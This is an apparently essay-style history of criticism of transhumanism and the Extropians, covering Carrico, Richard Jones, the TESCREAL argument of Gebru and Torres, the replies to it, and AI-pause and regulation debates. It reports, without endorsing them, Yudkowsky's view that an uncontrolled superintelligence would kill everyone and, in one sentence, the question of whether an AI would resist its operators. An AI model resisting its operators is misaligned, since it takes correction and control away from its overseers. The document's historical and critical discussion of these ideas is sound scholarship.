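P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism* reprints Carrico's short argument that superlative talk does political harm. Disruptive technical change, he says, makes people afraid that they are powerless and greedy for powers they cannot have. Futurologists play on both feelings by reducing many complicated developments to a simple story of transcendence or apocalypse. That story leaves out who bears the burdens, who benefits and who decides. This suits corporations and officials who already hold power, because they can claim that only they understand "accelerating" change and use that to justify bypassing democratic debate.

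Treatments for ageing are an example. Researchers study particular diseases of old age, and the political questions are which studies to fund, whether the treatments are safe and who will be able to get them. A futurologist then announces that medical knowledge is growing exponentially and that doctors will inevitably cure every disease, including ageing. Anyone who fears death has a reason to want this to be true. A dispute about who can afford a doctor looks minor compared with the prospect of living for centuries.

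Carrico thought such talk was already affecting policy. He wrote that US senators were quoting futurologists to justify raising the retirement age and the eligibility age for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. But for people who worked for a living, life expectancy at retirement was rising much more slowly than the futurologists predicted. These people would have to wait longer for their benefits because of a prediction that had not come true for them. However, Carrico named no senators, and politicians who want to cut spending have reasons to raise the retirement age anyway. The example makes his account plausible but does not show how much influence the futurologists had.

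The physicist Richard Jones had criticised transhumanists on technical grounds, particularly their hopes for nanotechnology and for copying minds into computers. In *Does transhumanism matter?*, he conceded that his criticism had achieved little, because many scientifically trained readers considered the movement mostly harmless. He thought Carrico had found a better reason to take it seriously, which was that transhumanists talk about technology much as everyone else does, but in more extreme terms. Many people who would never join such a movement also treat technology as a force with its own direction. Jones thought this view was harmful because people who see rapid progress in computing assume that healthcare and clean energy, which urgently need more effort, are advancing just as fast.

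Jones was more hopeful than Carrico about progress. His grandmother had grown up in rural Wales without electricity and with hardly any healthcare, and he thought billions of people had similar stories. He took the broken promises on Carrico's list as evidence that societies should have steered those technologies better, rather than never developed them. A reader objected that transhumanists were too varied for a single critique, since the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the Singularity, had little in common with a careful philosopher like Bostrom. Jones answered that the movement seemed happy with the publicity Kurzweil brought, and that he could not remember many prominent members repudiating him.

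### The market libertarians

Carrico had criticized the Extropians' politics before he wrote his essay in *Existenz*. In *Trouble in Libertopia*, Carrico (2004) described the anarcho-capitalists he had found among technology enthusiasts. In his account, they took the rule against starting force as an axiom and tried to derive a society from it. They reduced public life to contracts and considered whatever the market produced both efficient and fair. He objected that people must first agree on what counts as force, which cannot be derived from the axiom. He also argued that libertarians who call market outcomes voluntary by definition ignore the pressure under which many people sign contracts. Bell's private law is open to the first objection. It would let the holder of a claim put a debtor in a workhouse, and readers need some prior theory of rights to decide whether that is coercion or enforcement.

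Carrico agreed that central planning had lost the long debate over how to run an economy, but he thought the debate had been settled in favor of regulated markets. Markets have always depended on laws and customs, so he saw regulation as a normal part of a market, while libertarians saw it as interference. He also accused libertarians of treating markets as if they arose from human nature. That is not quite fair to More, who had said that markets depend on rules of property. The charge better fits Rossetto, who told the left to stop fighting the inevitable.

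In *Pancryptics* (2005), his dissertation on technology and privacy, Carrico wrote that technology enthusiasts had added a prediction to ordinary free-market thinking: they repeatedly claimed that some disruptive invention would soon sweep away regulation and let a stateless market emerge. The cypherpunks, a group of privacy activists, expected encryption to do this, while others put their hopes in virtual reality or nanotechnology. Someone who believes this has no need to persuade voters, much as Hughes had observed of people waiting for the Singularity.

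The Extropy Institute used the slogan "No death! No taxes!", which Carrico quoted in 2013. He considered the Extropians easy to classify because they stated their free-market politics openly. Liberal and socialist transhumanists were harder to classify, but he argued that their rhetoric still served the right, whatever they intended. Fewer than a quarter of the World Transhumanist Association's members were libertarians in Hughes's surveys, so Carrico's case against transhumanism as a whole depends on this claim about the rhetoric's effects. He explained how these effects might come about but did not measure them.

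### Superintelligence

Carrico criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, on technical and political grounds. Yudkowsky had argued that somebody would create a superintelligence sooner or later, so it was crucial to build a "friendly" one before anyone built a malevolent one. Carrico replied that Yudkowsky was not a leader in any real scientific field and that serious journals did not cite him. He also asked what kind of ethics would lead someone into an arms race with unnamed rivals for control of the world. Yudkowsky's scientific standing is weak evidence about whether he was right. The question about an arms race is a better criticism, and it matters more if superintelligence is possible.

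A co-founder of the Immortality Institute, a group that promoted life extension, complained that Carrico judged threats by whose politics they served. He imagined Carrico at the first atomic test, insisting that the bomb could not work because it would help neoconservatives. The complaint is fair where Carrico used political suspicion instead of technical argument, but he also had technical reasons for doubting that superintelligence was near.

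In the *Existenz* essay, Carrico wrote that AI's champions had always been wrong when they expected AI to arrive soon. He also thought they ignored the social and bodily sides of intelligence, and that the brain was more like a gland than a computer. He argued that faster chips would no more produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of abacuses would.

Later events have counted against these doubts. By late 2026, AI systems with no bodies were doing most of the programming and a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies. This work is intellectually demanding, and the systems could do it without resembling a brain or a gland.

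Carrico was right that faster chips alone would not be enough, since researchers also had to invent ways of training the models. AI had also not overtaken people at everything, and people still did most physical work. That may partly support his point about bodies, but it does not justify his comparison with a pile of abacuses.

Carrico's political argument did not depend on these doubts. The P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism* reprints a passage in which he was certain that, if something like machine intelligence did arrive, its politics would come out of many piecemeal struggles among the people it affected, and that futurologists arguing years in advance would have clarified none of those struggles.

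Carrico's claim that people must fight over who owns a technology, who profits from it and who decides how to use it still applies once powerful AI arrives. It may even matter more, because there is more to fight over. He also called talk of superintelligence a distraction from real problems, but that charge is much weaker once the machines are close enough to need rules. He similarly complained that talk of "existential risk", meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, encouraged centralised, military responses. It could have that effect even if the risk is real.

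His confidence in piecemeal struggle also assumed that people would have time for it. A legislature that spends two years on a law may find that much more capable systems have replaced the ones it meant to regulate. Lawmakers in that position need some argument about what is coming, even if much of it turns out to be wrong.

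## How the criticisms were applied to AI risk groups

Carrico's attack on Yudkowsky was an early version of an argument that became common in 2023, when critics traced fears about advanced AI back to the Extropians. Their targets included AI risk groups, the organisations and online communities that worry about a catastrophe from advanced AI. The Singularity Institute was one of the first such groups.

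### From the email list to AI risk

Several people who shaped these groups had taken part in the Extropians' discussions in the 1990s. Bostrom (2005) recalled in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the list and conferences also attracted people who "were not necessarily joiners", and he counted the economist Robin Hanson among the more thoughtful regulars. Hanson later shared a blog with Yudkowsky. Bostrom also posted to the list, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats to human survival.

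Yudkowsky had closer ties to the Extropians, and in 2000 Goertzel described him as one of the more interesting young people in the movement. Yudkowsky planned to write a "seed AI", a fairly simple program that could repeatedly make itself smarter by changing its own code. He expected it to solve the problems that other Extropians were working on directly. Discussions on his email list led to the Singularity Institute, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong, the website from which the rationalist community grew. Rationalists try to find and correct errors in their own reasoning.

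Goertzel also reported that Yudkowsky was a libertarian partly because of his childhood. Loving adults had tried to help him but did harm because they did not understand him, and he thought governments failed their citizens in the same way. This is More's argument about scattered knowledge, applied to a family. Goertzel's account is good evidence about Yudkowsky in 2000, but not about the politics of the thousands of people who later read LessWrong. Yudkowsky himself also changed his mind about the most important question, whether to build a smarter-than-human AI. He wanted to build one in 2000, but by 2023 he wanted governments to stop anyone from doing so.

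*The Future Is Extropian*, an essay by a former director of the Extropy Institute, makes the broader claim that Bitcoin, rationalism, research on human-level AI and the study of existential risk can be traced to the Extropians' mailing list. It describes the list as a kind of research laboratory where cryptographers, economists and philosophers tested one another's ideas. The author worked in the early 2000s with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and so knows some of these connections first-hand. But the author also presents a personal philosophy as the continuation of the Extropian tradition, and so has a reason to credit the list generously.

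The central idea of AI risk is older than the Extropians' mailing list, which gave people a place to discuss it. According to Bostrom's history, the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design still better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind.

### An early break over danger

Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of every political persuasion, and hoped to free the subject from the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier groups. In a declaration published in 1999, its members wrote that it would be tragic if technophobia and unnecessary bans kept people from the benefits of technology, but just as bad if that technology led to a war or accident that wiped out all intelligent beings. They called for a social order able to carry out responsible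 decisions, and endorsed no party or political programme.

By contrast, Hughes wrote, the Extropians occasionally discussed catastrophes on their list but generally dismissed them as either easy to remedy or acceptable given the rewards. Hughes became the association's secretary, so he had a reason to sharpen the contrast. Max More himself contributed to the founding documents. Eric Drexler, who spoke at the first Extropian conference, had set up the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology and make it safer. Still, the declaration mentioned extinction, while none of the five headings in More's 1996 Principles concerned danger.

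They also committed themselves to "the well-being of all sentience", which Hughes read as a utilitarian ethic replacing the Extropians' individualism. That change affected the AI risk groups more than the clause about extinction did. Utilitarians add up benefits and harms across everyone affected, so they can care more about preventing a disaster than about leaving people free to take risks.

### The TESCREAL argument

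Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement they now criticise, grouped the Extropians with the AI risk groups under the acronym TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect the Singularity, and modern cosmists expect minds running on computers to spread through space. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to look for the ways to do the most good. Longtermists give priority to the very long-run future.

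Torres explained the idea to general readers in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in June 2023. Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they wanted to know which ideologies were driving the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task.

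The critics first point out that many of the same people took part in several of the seven movements. Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of them. The overlap is easy to show for Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but "linked to" is a loose test, and Torres also applies it to Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, neither of whom started out on the Extropians' mailing list. Torres concedes that Extropianism is mostly defunct, but includes it because it helped form the later movements and passed on values such as "perpetual progress".

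Gebru and Torres next argue that the movements share a belief that advanced technology will bring either paradise or doom. They see the people who want to build AGI quickly and the people who fear it as holding the same worldview despite their disagreement. The Extropian list's 2002 poll supports this, as only 21% of respondents expected no single upheaval that would radically reshape humanity's future. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp found a similar outlook in the academic study of existential risk. They argued that a "techno-utopian" approach dominated the field, and that it defined existential risk by the loss of enormous future value rather than by human extinction.

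Movements can share a picture of the future without sharing an ethics, however. Torres quotes a calculation by Bostrom that begins with a 1% chance of a future containing 10⁵² digital lives. The expected number of lives is then 10⁵⁰. Reducing the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would save 10³⁰ lives in expectation, vastly more than the number of people now alive. Torres fears that people could use such sums to justify almost anything. The worry is reasonable, because the arithmetic sets no limit on what such a gain could outweigh. But Extropianism conflicts with longtermism on this point, although the TESCREAL acronym groups them together. More's Principles ruled out coercion even for the good of the whole, so an Extropian who followed them could not have used the sum to justify coercing anyone.

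The most serious charge concerns eugenics. Gebru and Torres distinguish an early wave, which began with Francis Galton's attempts to control who had children, from a later one that arose in the 1990s with genetic engineering. They place the TESCREAL movements in the later wave, which they argue kept the prejudices of the earlier one. Their main historical link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

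That link shows where the word came from, but not that More took his ideas from Huxley. An anarcho-capitalist also could not have accepted the worst of early eugenics, such as the forced sterilisation of some 64,000 people in the United States, because the state carried it out. Torres calls the newer kind "liberal eugenics" because it would leave the choice to individuals. The objection to forced sterilisation does not automatically apply to parents who choose for themselves, though prejudice can influence their choices too.

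Gebru and Torres therefore need evidence of prejudice in the later movements, and Hughes's history contains evidence both for and against it. In 2000 a neo-Nazi site joined a ring of linked transhumanist websites. Most participants abhorred its Nazism, but they disagreed about whether to expel the site, and the ring's owner closed the ring instead. A successor ring banned racist sites. In 2002 the World Transhumanist Association voted that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism.

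In January 2023 Torres also drew attention to an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised, called the email disgusting and said that it did not represent his views, then or now. Torres objected that Bostrom had not withdrawn the claim about race and intelligence. In his apology, Bostrom pointed to unequal access to education and healthcare, and left it to others to debate whether genes also played a part. Oxford condemned the views in the email and opened an investigation. According to Bostrom, the university told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

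The email is direct evidence of what a future leader of the field felt able to write on the list. It does not establish what other subscribers believed, and it has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

Finally, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas have great influence on AI, pointing to billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements. Torres cites Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who co-founded two organisations that study existential risk. Tallinn's investment is good evidence that people worried about AI helped to start the AI race, but how much they drive it today is less clear. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and those companies would have had reason to build lucrative AI systems even if the Extropians had never existed.

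Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems with well-defined uses, because nobody can design adequate tests for a machine meant to do everything. They add that talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for present harms. Their argument about testing is serious, and it doesn't depend on any connection between people in AI and transhumanism.

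### The replies

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan granted that the concept can help outsiders understand assumptions that people in Silicon Valley leave unstated, but objected that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting the rest. Brennan's counterexample is an effective altruist who finds the arguments about dangerous AI convincing but rejects transhumanism and Extropianism. These positions are consistent, because a person can worry that a machine might kill people now alive without hoping to live for centuries.

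Gebru and Torres anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that many people working on AGI do not hold these views, and their claim is about what drives the race as a whole. A LessWrong post, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, defends a stronger claim, that all TESCREALists want more or less the same "posthuman paradise among the stars". When a reader asked why, in that case, critics did not call them posthumanists, the reply was that academics already use that word for something else. But if the shared vision defines the group, Brennan's effective altruist does not belong to it, however many friends they have in the other movements.

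Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied in 2023 with the essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, and they were still disputing the acronym in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* The word "conspiracy" is too strong for the *First Monday* paper, whose argument draws on public writings and reported funding and does not depend on a secret plan.

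The case for a left futurism has better support. In 2002 Hughes described the novelist H. G. Wells, who imagined a world socialist government, as perhaps the most transhumanist of the early socialists. He also described the futurist FM-2030, who wanted world government and direct electronic democracy. These examples show that transhumanism does not have to lead to free markets. They are a poor defence against the charge about eugenics, because many left-leaning progressives of the early twentieth century also worried about the quality of the human gene pool, as Bostrom's history notes.

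In September 2025, Max More used his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, to accuse Aaron Kheriaty and the journalist Matt Taibbi of misrepresenting transhumanism.

A more general objection is that the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Galton also helped invent correlation and regression, and researchers who use them are not endorsing eugenics. Whether an AI system would resist its operators likewise depends on how people build and train it. But origins do matter to the question Gebru and Torres asked, which was why so many people set out to build AGI. They also matter if people believe something mainly because their friends do. The belief may still be correct, but its history is then a good reason to look for independent evidence.

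### Are the AI risk groups libertarian?

Several leaders of AI risk groups have asked for more government control of technology, which we would not expect if the groups had inherited the Extropians' politics. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter urging AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* reports that Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. He was also willing for states to enforce it by bombing data centres.

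The same essay cites Bostrom's earlier calculation that delaying technological development by over ten million years might be justified if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. This conclusion contrasts sharply with the Extropians' impatience with the FDA.

More remained closer to the old position. In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) took More's essay on AI risk to mean that people could either take fright and try to stop advanced AI, or appreciate its benefits and hurry to obtain them. Wood, who generally admires More's writing, objected that there were other options. More argued the point with Yudkowsky, who also came from the Extropian movement, at a transhumanist event in January 2026. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Yudkowsky maintained that if anyone builds a superintelligence whose workings nobody understands, everyone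 will die, while More replied that excessive caution does existential harm of its own.

Libertarians outside the movement also opposed the pause. The free-market magazine Reason (2023) compared the letter with failed prophecies, including a forecast that 75% of animal species would be extinct before 2000. These failures are a good reason to ask forecasters for evidence, but they cannot show that every forecast of disaster is wrong, and nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

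Yudkowsky could propose a moratorium and still be a libertarian, because even supporters of a minimal state want it to protect people from being killed, and he thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone. His proposal is incompatible with anarcho-capitalism, however, because a worldwide ban needs governments that can override any private agreement to break it.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has asked for less than a moratorium, but his proposals are harder to reconcile with a minimal state. In a *New York Times* article in June 2025, he called for a federal law requiring the developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks. Such a law would regulate companies that had not harmed anyone. Amodei has also supported export controls on advanced chips, which forbid sales that both the buyer and the seller want, though a defender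 of the minimal state might accept the controls as national defence.

In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. Disclosure rules could have that effect, because large companies can more easily afford to comply, but a law limited to the most powerful models would spare most small developers. Sacks's complaint about Anthropic's motives is also very different from that of the Extropians' left-wing critics, who thought the movement wanted too little government.

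Some critics on the other side have also dropped the libertarian label. In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris called the movements a cult, as critics had called the Extropians in the 1990s, but described their ideologies as "crypto-authoritarian". The term has some basis in Yudkowsky's willingness to use force against data centres, but it fits the rest of the bundle badly, since that includes More and people who want AI companies left alone.

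### Influence and resemblance

Later critics often make arguments similar to those of earlier ones. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, an academic article, argues that people who put their faith in technology have long treated it as a way out of political and ethical disputes. Barbrook and Cameron had made much the same criticism of *Wired*, and Carrico of the transhumanists. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* linked the 2023 letter to a longtermist pursuit of "techno-utopia" and reported critics who thought its signatories had missed the point.

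Torres's arguments resemble those of Barbrook and Cameron and of Carrico, but this does not prove that Torres learned from them. In the Truthdig article, Torres mentions none of the three and relies mainly on the words of the people being criticised. Torres told the writer R. U. Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, about first encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and soon publishing a critique of it. Torres then spent years inside the movement. This experience is enough to explain the article's arguments, though Torres may also have read Carrico, who was writing about the same people at the time.

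Morris credits Torres and the investor Nic Carter with shaping his thinking about Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Hughes and Bostrom both took More's explanation of his new name from Regis's 1994 *Wired* article, so Regis supplied part of the story that transhumanists told about themselves.

By 2025, left-wing magazines commonly used the acronym TESCREAL to introduce the Extropians. Jacobin (2025) listed Extropianism among ideologies it considered highly influential in Silicon Valley, and associated many of the industry's leaders with a future in which digital beings replace biological humans. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, an interview for *Tribune*, Midlane (2025) asked Torres why these ideas deserved attention. Torres answered that the world is full of bizarre ideologies with little power, but that the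 TESCREAL bundle is an exception.
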